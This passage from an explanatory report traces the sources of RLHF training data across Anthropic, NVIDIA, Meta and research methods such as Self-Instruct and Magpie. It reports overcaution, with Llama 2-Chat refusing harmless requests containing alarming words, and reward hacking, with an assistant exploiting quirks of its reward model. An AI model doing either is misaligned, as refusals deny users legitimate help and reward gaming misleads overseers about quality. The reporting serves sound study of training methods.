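At the comparison stage, people wrote the prompts and rated the answers. The reinforcement learning stage used no new human ratings, and a language model had written 73% of its prompts. Anthropic's assistant is therefore an example of training on rater-written prompts only with respect to its comparison data.

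The assistant learned about equally fast from both kinds of prompt, so Anthropic combined them. The result is encouraging for developers who can't afford half a million prompts from raters, but it doesn't show that the model-written prompts covered anything new. A model that continues a list of ten raters' requests will probably write more of the same kind, so subjects that raters neglected are likely to remain rare.

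Earlier steps also used other people's writing. Before training a reward model on raters' choices, Anthropic trained it on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Half of the text used to prepare the initial model also came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The people who wrote on these sites were not Anthropic's customers, but many had written their questions because they needed an answer.

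Anthropic applied the same training, with almost no code in the comparisons or prompts, to models that had already learned Python. The larger models became slightly better at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the smaller ones became worse. Putting a few example conversations in front of the original model's input worked slightly better than this training. Rufus-Air, by contrast, got worse at coding after training on unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts. It started from a different model and used a different reward, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to predict whether a model will keep a skill that the prompts neglect.

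### How much the weekly updates helped

Raters clearly preferred the assistant trained on all three rounds to one trained on the first two. However, the newer assistant had about 20% more data and better training settings, either of which might explain the improvement.

Anthropic therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness alone. It trained one model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another, with identical settings, on a mixture of the same size containing about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three rounds. Raters clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

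A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data also suggests that size mattered little:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

Accuracy is the share of raters' choices that the reward model predicts correctly, P is its number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the comparisons raises accuracy by about one percentage point, and 20% more comparisons raise it by less than a third of a point.

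The controlled experiment is good evidence that the later data was better, but weaker evidence that the current assistant's answers made it better, because other things changed over the same months. The paper acknowledges that the raters had probably improved. They had also received the Slack message suggesting more ambitious requests. In the online round, Upwork raters could edit an answer, and Anthropic then recorded a comparison between the edited version and the original, though the paper puts these comparisons at under 10% of that round's data. An experiment with the same raters and prompts, changing only the model that wrote the answers, would separate these causes.

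### Where the reward model stopped being reliable

Having raters check every version of an assistant is slow and expensive, so Anthropic also tested reliability without raters. It split the comparisons from the first two rounds in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained an assistant to score highly on the first reward model and used the second only to monitor progress.

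For roughly the first 150,000 training samples, the two reward models gave similar scores. After that, the first gave the assistant higher scores than the second, because the assistant had begun to exploit quirks that the first reward model had picked up from its half of the data. Larger reward models were less prone to this than small ones.

The KL penalty could do little to prevent this. Anthropic set β to 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the score by less than 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference from 50% to only 52.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

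The figure of 150,000 applies to this setup, in which each reward model had only half of the data. A reward model trained on all of it might have stayed reliable for longer. The test may also be too lenient, because the same raters produced both halves. If they preferred answers with invented web addresses, both reward models would learn to score such answers highly, and the scores would keep rising together while the answers got worse.

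During training, the reward model predicted much larger gains than raters' choices later showed, and a good part of the gap came from the prompts. The reward model had scored single answers at the end of stored conversations, in which other models had written the earlier answers. When raters tested the assistants live, the assistants had written those earlier answers too. Raters wrote the human side in both cases, but the different earlier answers were enough to make the prediction too optimistic. Stored customer conversations would have the same weakness as a test, since an older model would have written half of each one.

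### The assistant against hired writers

Anthropic also hired professional writers, separately from its raters, to write both sides of conversations between a person and an ideal assistant. It then replaced the writers' final answers with answers from two of its own models, one trained to be helpful and harmless and the other trained only to be helpful. To avoid cherry-picking, it generated 17 answers with each model, ranked them with the reward model and used the middle-ranked answer. Raters preferred the helpful and harmless model's answers to the writers' about 57% of the time (a later passage of the paper says 56%), and the helpful-only model's answers 51% of the time.

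Bai and colleagues cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this. They considered many of the writers' prompts "softball questions", such as a request to explain fracking to someone who had heard rumours about it, and doubted that asking an assistant for such help had much practical value. When the researchers questioned the assistant themselves, it first answered that five is greater than seven. When they challenged this, it gave a confused argument about numbers "in isolation" and ended by calling five the smaller number.

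The assistant's narrow win over the writers therefore depends on easy prompts that nobody needed answered. That weakness is to be expected when people are paid to invent requests, and it affects a test more directly than training. The paper's other human tests also relied on paid raters' conversations, so they measure how well the assistant pleased people like those who had trained it and leave its performance with customers untested.

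### NVIDIA's criticism and its alternative

Companies can publish rater-written prompts, an advantage that has little to do with quality. Bai and colleagues argue that developers who build their training data from customers' conversations can cite privacy to justify keeping it secret. They recommend keeping data for this kind of training separate from commercial data and sharing it openly. Anthropic did this, so other researchers could audit and criticise its comparisons.

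*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, rates HH-RLHF as poor in both quality and diversity. It says early public datasets used simple prompts with little variety, answers from a few weak models, and raters or volunteers whose work had limited quality control. HH-RLHF is also entirely in English.

The critics were applying the standards of May 2025 and presenting a competing dataset, but much of their criticism matches what Anthropic had already reported. Its researchers selected raters with spot-checks and wrote that they had achieved their results without sophisticated quality control. The simple prompts are harder to blame on the raters, since Wang and colleagues themselves attribute them to the limits of the models at the time. They also suggest that people who used ChatGPT before April 2023 may have kept their non-English requests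 simple because they didn't expect much from it. If so, customers' prompts from 2022 might have been simple as well.

NVIDIA took prompts from real users, though not its own customers. HelpSteer3-Preference draws on two public collections of ChatGPT conversations: ShareGPT, which has about 90,000 that users chose to share, and WildChat-1M, which has about a million. NVIDIA took the coding and non-English prompts from ShareGPT and the general and scientific ones from WildChat, selecting the WildChat prompts to cover a range of topics and difficulty levels.

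NVIDIA used strangers' conversations, which need cleaning that rater-written prompts mostly don't. It used automatic and manual filters to remove personal information and unsafe content, and told raters to flag any real names, addresses or phone numbers that remained. Raters also had to reject requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, which are among the things people ask for when they have a real problem. The remaining prompts are closer to everyday use than invented ones, but the cleaning removed some of the most personal and important requests.

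NVIDIA did not want ChatGPT's text in the data, so it replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns with answers from other models but kept the users' messages. This can make a conversation slightly odd, for example when a user thanks the assistant for something it no longer said. A check of around a hundred conversations suggested that this was rare. For each comparison, two models from a pool of 17 wrote the final answers.

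The rating process was much stricter than Anthropic's. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged scientific answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers.

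NVIDIA then kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and averaged them. If five people gave −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, it would keep the last three, record a score of 2, and drop the ratings from the two people who preferred the first answer. NVIDIA discarded a pair if the three closest ratings were more than two points apart, or if at least one person said that neither answer was valid. This left 40,476 comparisons.

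On these, Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 63%. It measures how well raters agreed with one another after NVIDIA had removed the outlying ratings and the most disputed pairs, while Anthropic's is a plain percentage for agreement between raters and researchers, with no such clean-up. Careful rating probably accounts for part of the difference, but these numbers don't show how much.

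Reward models trained on the data performed well. Among those that output only a score, the best results were 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model can identify the better answer. The best earlier reward models on those tests' rankings had reached 70.1% and 64.3%. Reward models that wrote a critique before scoring reached 84.2% and 75.1%, or 85.5% and 78.6% when NVIDIA averaged 32 scores for each answer. But they need over 100 times as much computation to score an answer, which makes them much less practical for RLHF. NVIDIA used one of the score-only models to train Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from visitors to Chatbot Arena (now Arena), rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Training it instead with the reward model from NVIDIA's previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, raised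 the score to 80.7.

That previous dataset also took prompts from ShareGPT, so the extra 6.3 points can't measure the benefit of using real people's prompts over invented ones. Wang and colleagues did not train a reward model on HH-RLHF for comparison. Even if they had, a better score for HelpSteer3-Preference could have come from its different answers, raters or rating rules instead of its prompts.

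## Llama 2-Chat and Claude 3: released models that excluded user data

After Anthropic's 2022 paper on its assistant, Meta and Anthropic made similar choices for models they released to the public. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023 and said it had used none of its users' data. Anthropic said the same of Claude 3 in March 2024. Anthropic's promise was more specific than Meta's, but Meta explained its comparisons in detail, while Anthropic disclosed much less about what it had used instead of user data. Both companies have since started to train on some of their users' conversations.

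### Meta's raters and their 1.4 million comparisons

Llama 2-Chat is the conversational version of Llama 2, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download under Meta's licence. The largest has 70 billion parameters. Like OpenAI, Meta first trained the model to imitate example answers. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper Meta published with the models, reports that many third-party examples lacked variety and quality. Meta set aside millions of them and collected 27,540 examples from its own vendors, with raters writing both the prompts and the answers. Meta's researchers compared 180 of these answers with answers from the trained model and found that the model's were often as good. They concluded that raters could be more useful comparing answers than writing them.

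For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt and received one answer from each of two versions of the model. Meta also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to make the answers differ more. The rater had to pick one answer and say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, with "unsure" counting as negligibly better. OpenAI had asked its raters to rank up to nine answers to each prompt. Meta used only two because it wanted the widest possible range of prompts, and judging two answers takes less time than ranking nine, which leaves raters more time to write prompts.

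Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately. In the safety task, raters wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, then chose the better answer. Bai and colleagues had recommended choosing the better answer after Anthropic's raters picked the worse one in red-teaming conversations. In 18% of Meta's safety comparisons, only the chosen answer was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta dropped any comparison in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

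Meta chose its raters more strictly than Anthropic had. Candidates took four tests, which covered grammar, sensitive topics, judging answers and writing them. One test had 31 questions about the quality of answers, and candidates passed only if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. Choosing raters this way reduces the chance of the poor agreement that Anthropic found between its raters and its researchers, but it also makes the comparisons reflect the preferences of Meta's staff more closely.

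Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding raters and they became faster with practice. The total was 1,418,091, about eight and a half times as many as Meta counted in Anthropic's public data. The raters wrote the prompts, but Meta had some control over the prompt distribution because it told them to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to harder ones that would teach the model new skills.

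### Adding the strength of a preference to the loss

In 2022 Anthropic had dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike. Meta kept them all and used the strength of each preference in the loss, by subtracting a margin, m, from the gap between the two scores:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The two answers about the blue sky scored 1.2 and 0.2, a gap of 1.0, so the ordinary loss is 0.31 when the rater picks the higher-scoring answer. If the rater marks that answer as significantly better and the margin is 1, subtracting the margin from the gap leaves 0. The loss rises to −log σ(0), or 0.69, which is the ordinary loss for two answers with equal scores. The push to widen the gap rises from 0.27 to 0.50. The reward model would have to widen the gap to 2.0 to bring the loss back down to 0.31.

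Meta tried a small and a large set of margins. For a gap of 1.0, they give these losses:

| Rater's preference | Small margin | Loss | Large margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.69 | 3 | 2.13 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.54 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

Adding a margin improved the helpfulness reward model only slightly. The model predicted 62.5% of raters' choices correctly without a margin, 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. Most of the improvement came from pairs where one answer was significantly better. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the small margin and to 80.7% with the large one. The large margin slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so chance could explain part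 of a half-point difference.

Training a reward model with margins also widens the gaps between scores beyond what the raters' choices alone would justify, so developers can no longer use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert a gap into the percentage of raters who would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Meta found that margins pushed the scores towards two extremes, and warned that PPO and similar algorithms can be sensitive to such changes in the reward.

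### Why Meta kept collecting new comparisons

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. When a prompt asked how to cheat customers by selling them cars that didn't run, Llama 2-Chat refused. The safety reward model gave the refusal 0.95 and the helpfulness reward model gave it 0.20. Each reward model's accuracy depended heavily on how strongly the rater had preferred one answer:

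| Rater's preference | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

These figures come from each reward model's own test set. For the closest pairs, the reward models did little better than guessing. Raters also agreed less on close pairs, so part of the problem is that neither answer may be clearly better. Meta argues that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving Llama 2-Chat.

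However, clear differences between answers became rarer as the work went on. As Llama 2-Chat improved, raters more often had to choose between two good answers, and the share of "negligibly better" choices rose sharply. Anthropic had also found later comparisons harder to predict.

*Llama 2* reports that Meta collected comparisons of its latest models' answers before each new round of training to keep its reward models from going out of date. The comparisons came in weekly batches, which also supplied more prompts for training. The reward models' accuracy was still rising when Meta had used all 1.4 million comparisons, which suggests that more would have improved it further.

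Meta trained five successive versions this way. Up to the fourth, it used rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model learned to imitate it. Meta then added PPO. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, apparently because it had learned only from the second version's answers. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data largely solved the problem.

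### What Meta's exclusion covers

In the model card, a short description of the model at the end of the Llama 2 paper, Meta writes, "Neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning datasets include Meta user data." Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and fine-tuning is everything after it, including training on the comparisons. The statement therefore covers every stage, though Meta doesn't define "Meta user data" in the card.

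Meta did use data from other companies' users. It combined its own comparisons with about 1.5 million from public datasets, including more than a million from Stack Exchange and others from Anthropic's 2022 work and OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. Meta first used the public comparisons to start training its reward models. It kept them because they didn't seem to do harm and might stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Llama 2-Chat is therefore good evidence that a company can train a model without its own users' data, but it doesn't show how well rater-written prompts would work alone.

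Meta tested the finished model on more than 4,000 prompts it had collected itself. For conversations with several turns, raters wrote prompts while talking to ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat or both. The prompts included a question about how to stop losing one's keys and an instruction to play one of Santa's elves. Meta sorted the prompts into five categories, none of which was coding. Raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT in 36% of cases, with ties counted separately. The figure rose to 44% when Meta removed the standing instructions it had given ChatGPT.

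These results suggest that Llama 2-Chat was competitive with ChatGPT on the kinds of requests paid raters invent. Meta did not train a second version on its users' prompts, so the tests can't show how much excluding those prompts hurt its performance.

The Llama 2 paper describes one weakness that a different mix of prompts might have reduced. As Meta added more safety data, the model became too cautious about harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as one about a dessert called "sex in a pan". Raters trying to provoke harmful answers may seldom think of such requests, although people looking for the recipe will make them. But a developer could also ask raters to write these prompts, so the example supports better instructions for raters as much as it supports using customer data.

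### Claude 3: a more specific promise with less detail

Anthropic had a chat product and paying API customers when it released Claude 3, so its users' conversations were the kind of prompts a developer would want. In *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the model card for Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic says it trained none of them on prompts or outputs submitted by users or customers, including free users, Claude Pro subscribers and API customers. Meta's phrase "Meta user data" is less specific about whose data it covers and what kind.

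Anthropic lists four sources of training data: public information from the internet up to August 2023, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, and data it generated internally. In a separate passage on labour, it says data workers choose the outputs they prefer so that models can learn from those preferences, grade outputs, and try to make the models misbehave. It adds that this work mainly serves its safety research and that only "select aspects" of the work are used to train its models.

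Anthropic doesn't say in the card how many comparisons it used or who wrote the prompts. Contractors may have written them, as in 2022, but "data we generate internally" could mean prompts from Anthropic's staff or from a model. Anthropic does say that some of the human feedback it used to fine-tune Claude is public, and cites its 2022 work. At least some version of Claude therefore learned from the raters' conversations in HH-RLHF, though the card doesn't specify how much they contributed to Claude 3.

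The promise also leaves a gap for third-party data. If a business sold Anthropic its customers' conversations with a different chatbot, the promise would still be true, because those customers would not have submitted anything to Anthropic. The same applies to chats people have posted online, such as the ShareGPT conversations NVIDIA used for its comparisons. Nothing in the card suggests that Anthropic bought or collected other services' chats, but the wording doesn't exclude it.

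The promise also covers only the Claude 3 models. Anthropic ran classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on users' prompts and outputs to catch misuse. The model card doesn't specify what data Anthropic used to train those classifiers.

Claude 3, which was trained without users' data, matched the strongest models of early 2024 on public tests. Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. On the programming problems in HumanEval, it scored 84.9%, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4, although Anthropic noted that others had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4. But these tests use questions with answers a program can check, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles open-ended requests, where customers' prompts seem most likely to help.

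### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic repeated its claim on 20 June 2024, when it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It promised not to train its generative models on users' data without their explicit permission, and said that to date it had "not used any customer or user-submitted data" for this purpose. Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, and Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) both quoted the passage that day. The promise allowed Anthropic to start training on such data with users' permission, after which the statement that it had used none would no longer be true.

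A 2026 copy of the launch post still contains Anthropic's promise about permission, but the sentence beginning "To date" is gone. Anyone who wants to know what the company claimed in 2024 therefore has to rely on other people's copies. Removing an outdated sentence may be reasonable, since a new reader could take "to date" to mean the present.

Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (December 2024) reports that Anthropic still didn't train on consumers' or businesses' data by default, but could do so when someone clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, as a message beside the button explained. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (December 2024) lists only the public internet and datasets from other businesses as sources of personal data. However, the notice covers only data from third parties, so its omission of users' conversations is weak evidence that Anthropic didn't train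 on them.

Anthropic had begun to train on some users' data by the time it released Claude 4 in 2025. The card for those models lists data from users "who have opted in" among the sources, as quoted in the *Anthropic Transparency Report* by CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University. One way to opt in was the Development Partner Program. One version of Anthropic's privacy guidance gives this programme's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as an example of data that users allow it to use. The programme first appeared in Anthropic's privacy policy on 1 May 2025, according to the company's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

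Much more data became available with the consumer terms that Anthropic announced on 28 August 2025. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions from people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, if they allow it. Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until 8 October, extended from 28 September, to decide. After that, they had to make a choice to continue using Claude.

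The setting is on unless a user turns it off, though the announcement calls this a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms. Previously, users had to turn training on. Goldfarb (2025), a law firm's note to clients, also describes training as the default. Many people keep the default setting, and someone who read Anthropic's promise of "explicit permission" in 2024 might not expect an unchanged switch to count as permission.

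People who allow training also agree to let Anthropic keep their data for five years, while the limit for other conversations remains 30 days. The longer period increases the risk that stored conversations will leak. Users can delete a conversation to keep it out of future training, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

### Anthropic's present rules

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) says that even with the setting off, the company may use conversations that its systems flag for a safety review, including to train models for its Safeguards team. The consumer terms, which the monitoring site ConductAtlas reproduces, allow training on flagged material for a wider set of purposes, including to "advance our safety research". In December 2024, Axios reported that Anthropic could use flagged conversations to improve its detection of abuse, but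 not to train its models.

Feedback is the other exception. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the training setting is on. Files that Claude reads through a connected service such as Google Drive are also excluded from the training data, unless their text is copied into the conversation.

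Business customers have stronger protection. The August 2025 change did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, including access through Amazon or Google. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a separate page for these customers, says the company doesn't train on their data by default but may do so if they send feedback. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn off the feedback buttons for everyone in the organisation.

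According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company removes the link between consumers' chats and their accounts, and tries to filter or obscure sensitive details, before using the chats. This can hide who wrote a prompt, but a description of a rare illness or a small company's plans may still identify someone.

Anthropic doesn't specify on any of these pages whether it uses customers' prompts for comparisons, for reinforcement learning or for both. In its current notice for people without an account, it lists its sources of personal data, which include conversations from users who opted in, sent feedback or had content flagged. It says it may use personal data from any of its sources at every stage, including pretraining, work with human ratings, and safety testing. The notice still uses the words "opted into", although consumers now have to opt out.

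### Reasons and objections

Anthropic says users' conversations will help its systems detect harmful content without flagging so many harmless chats, and will make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. Both benefits are plausible. A real coding session can involve a large, messy program that a paid rater would struggle to invent, and false alarms are easier to reduce with examples of how people talk. But the announcement includes no measurements of either benefit, so it doesn't show how much quality Anthropic had given up by excluding users' data.

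Competition may also have influenced Anthropic's decision. In *Anthropic da un giro en la privacidad*, an article from the Open University of Catalonia, computer science professor Antonio Pita calls the decision a mixture of pragmatism and the need to compete. He thinks real conversations could make Claude more accurate, and that Anthropic was at a disadvantage without them. He also sees harm to its reputation, because some people had chosen Claude for its caution about privacy. This is Pita's judgement about the market, and he gives no evidence from inside the company.

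Wheeler places the change among similar opt-out systems at other large AI companies, which have raised concerns about how much control users have. Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up and made them decide, which is more than a quiet change of policy, but training was already switched on in the pop-up, so agreeing was easier than refusing. A choice with neither option preselected would be better evidence of what users want, though it would probably give Anthropic less data.

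Meta now gives its American users less choice than Anthropic does. According to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, people in the United States cannot opt out of training on their conversations with Meta AI, the company's assistant. People in the European Union and the United Kingdom can object through a form in Meta's privacy centre. Since December 2025 Meta has also used text and voice chats with the assistant to target advertising on its services, and US users can avoid this only by not using Meta AI.

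Meta's 2023 statement about Llama 2-Chat covered only the data behind that family of models, so a different practice for later models would not make it false. Anthropic's claim about Claude 3 was limited in the same way. An older model's card can remain accurate long after the company's policy has changed, so users who want to know whether a company trains on their conversations need its current rules.

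### Can outsiders verify that a company used no customer data?

Outsiders can check what a company promised more easily than whether it kept the promise. Open Terms Archive compares successive versions of terms, and the blogs that copied Anthropic's statement in June 2024 preserved a sentence the company later removed, but these records contain no training data.

A model's answers could sometimes disprove a company's claim that it excluded user data from training. If the model reproduced a long passage that someone had typed only into the company's product, that would be strong evidence that the company had trained on it. Not finding such a passage would be much weaker evidence that the company had excluded user data, because a model can learn from a prompt without repeating it.

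The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores how much developers disclose. Its May 2024 edition included both Claude 3 and Llama 2, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) describes the process for that edition. Each company wrote a report on its main model, the researchers scored the disclosures, and the company could dispute the scores. A high score therefore means that a company answered many questions. The scoring doesn't include checking those answers against the company's datasets.

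For example, the later Stanford report gives Anthropic a score of 1 for disclosing its data acquisition methods and quotes the Claude 4 card as the evidence. Quoting the card is a fair way to measure disclosure, but it doesn't independently confirm what the card says.

Companies also disclose least about data and labour, the areas that would show where prompts came from and who wrote them. Tech Policy Press reports that the average transparency score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, while developers remained secretive about both areas. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average had fallen to 40 and that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. The researchers had added new questions, including some on data acquisition and the use of products, and new companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. The 18-point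 fall therefore can't be read simply as greater secrecy, although the researchers do conclude that earlier progress had deteriorated.

Independent work on Anthropic's privacy policies has been more useful for finding gaps than for checking facts. *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024), an analysis of risks from Claude, raises concerns about a lack of transparency in privacy policies and the use of third-party data. The second concern applies directly to Claude 3's unspecified "non-public data from third parties", but identifying it doesn't show what the data contained.

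Axios reported in 2024 that AI companies mostly didn't have to disclose where their training data came from, but that privacy laws required them to explain how they used customers' data. A company therefore has a legal reason, as well as a reputational one, to be accurate in its privacy policy. More recent rules may require fuller disclosure. ConductAtlas lists California's law on AI training data transparency and the EU's AI Act among the regulations relevant to Anthropic's training clause. Someone would still need to check a company's own summary against the data.

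To check properly that a developer excluded user data, an independent auditor would need access to the training prompts and to records of where each one came from. The auditor could trace a random sample back to the raters who wrote the prompts, and search the full set for conversations from the company's product logs. Meta's account is somewhat easier to believe than Anthropic's because Meta explains where its comparisons came from, week by week, and describes how the raters worked. But Meta has published only totals and examples, not the logs an auditor would need. Anthropic went further in 2022 by releasing HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that anyone can read, but a public dataset can't show that a developer used no other data.

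## Self-Instruct, Constitutional AI and Nemotron-4: prompts written by a model

An auditor can trace a rater-written prompt back to the person who wrote it. A prompt written by a language model, like most of the reinforcement learning prompts for Anthropic's 2022 assistant, is harder to trace because its text depends on the examples in the model's input and on everything the model learned in training. People may also have supplied those examples or judged the answers.

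### Self-Instruct: adding to a list of tasks

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write the tasks for its own training. They and their labmates at the University of Washington first wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and an example answer. GPT-3 then added to this pool in rounds.

In each round, the researchers' software draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier, and GPT-3 continues the list. Suppose one of the eight is "Write a polite email asking a landlord to fix a broken heater", and GPT-3 adds three more:

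- Write a polite email asking a landlord to fix a broken window.
- Write a short note asking a neighbour to return a ladder.
- Decide whether a hotel review is positive or negative.

Before adding an instruction to the pool, the software compares it with those already there using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A new instruction must score below 0.7 to join. The instruction about the window shares 11 of its 12 words with the one about the heater, so it scores 0.92 and the software drops it. The instruction about the note to the neighbour has 11 words, and six of them ("write", "a", "asking", "a", "to" and "a") match, which gives 2 × 6 / (12 + 11) = 0.52. This instruction and the one about the hotel review both join the pool and can serve as examples in later rounds.

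This filter catches repeated wording but misses the same task in different words. "Draft a courteous message requesting that the landlord repair the heating" is the same task as the original, but it scores only 0.17, so it would join the pool.

GPT-3 also writes an answer to each task and, if the task needs one, an input such as the text of the hotel review. For tasks that involve choosing a label, it picks the label first and then writes an input to match, because when it wrote the input first, the inputs tended to fit one label. For example, it usually wrote correct sentences for tasks about spotting grammar errors.

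The pool grew to 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 of them, each with one example, and judged that 92% described a valid task. The input suited the instruction in 79% of cases, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%. Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 to imitate all the answers, including the flawed ones. A developer who only needs prompts for comparisons or reinforcement learning can discard the answers and have the model in training write new ones, so the poor quality of the original answers matters less.

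Self-Instruct used no human ratings of answers, and its 175 seed tasks were the only new human data in the training. The resulting model still came close to an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on customers' prompts and people's example answers. On a public benchmark of 119 research tasks, the original GPT-3 scored 6.8, GPT-3 trained with Self-Instruct scored 39.9 and the InstructGPT model scored 40.8. On new instructions that experts had written, human judges put the Self-Instruct model five percentage points behind the InstructGPT model. The two models differed both in their prompts and in who wrote the answers, so the gap doesn't measure the value of customers' prompts alone. The results do suggest that a model can learn the basic skill of following instructions from very little human data.

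### Constitutional AI: prompts and comparisons from people and models

*Self-Instruct* left people out of almost everything. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* removed them from one job, deciding which answers were harmful, and kept them for others. The prompts came from both people and a model, which wrote new ones after reading a few examples:

| Prompts | Written by people | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
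| Red-teaming, both stages | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness, both stages | 135,296 | 0 |
| Red-teaming, reinforcement learning only | 0 | 491,142 |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning only | 0 | 474,300 |
| Total | 177,792 | 1,105,777 |

Reinforcement learning used all of these prompts, so a model had written 86% of them.

In the first stage, a model that Anthropic had already trained to be helpful answered the red-teaming prompts, often harmfully. The same model then criticised each answer according to a written principle and rewrote it. Anthropic trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

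In the second stage, people supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and a language model supplied all 182,831 for harmlessness, one for each red-teaming prompt from the first stage. This judging model read the conversation, two answers and one of 16 principles chosen at random, then chose between the answers. Anthropic trained the reward model on the probability the judging model gave each answer, not just on its choice. If the judging model gave answer A a 70% probability, the loss was lowest when the reward model also predicted 70%, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means scoring A about 0.85 higher than the other answer. Anthropic also tried having the judging model reason step by step first, but this pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The trained assistant then gave more extreme answers, so Anthropic limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

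Human testers judged the assistant trained this way less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human comparisons for both qualities. However, the test favoured the newer assistant, because Anthropic had told the testers to mark down evasive refusals. The raters whose comparisons trained the older assistant had no such instruction and had probably rewarded refusals.

All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts, so the experiment provides evidence about replacing human judges with a model but not about replacing human-written prompts. The harmlessness training still depended on people, because raters had written 42,496 of the red-teaming prompts.

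### Magpie: prompts without examples

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Magpie* that a chat model can write prompts without any examples, using Meta's open Llama 3 models. Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, where the user's message normally goes between a marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. The researchers gave Llama 3 only the first marker. It continued with something a user might ask and stopped where the user's turn would end. The researchers then put this message into the normal format to get an answer.

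Repeating this produced three million prompts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and one million from the 70-billion-parameter version. Writing the three million prompts took about an hour and a half on a server with four graphics processors, while answering them took 50 hours. At cloud prices, a thousand prompts with answers cost $0.12 from the smaller model and $1.10 from the larger.

To make comparisons, Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 answer each selected prompt five times. A public reward model scored the answers, and the researchers stored the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They used no human ratings of their own and no seed prompts.

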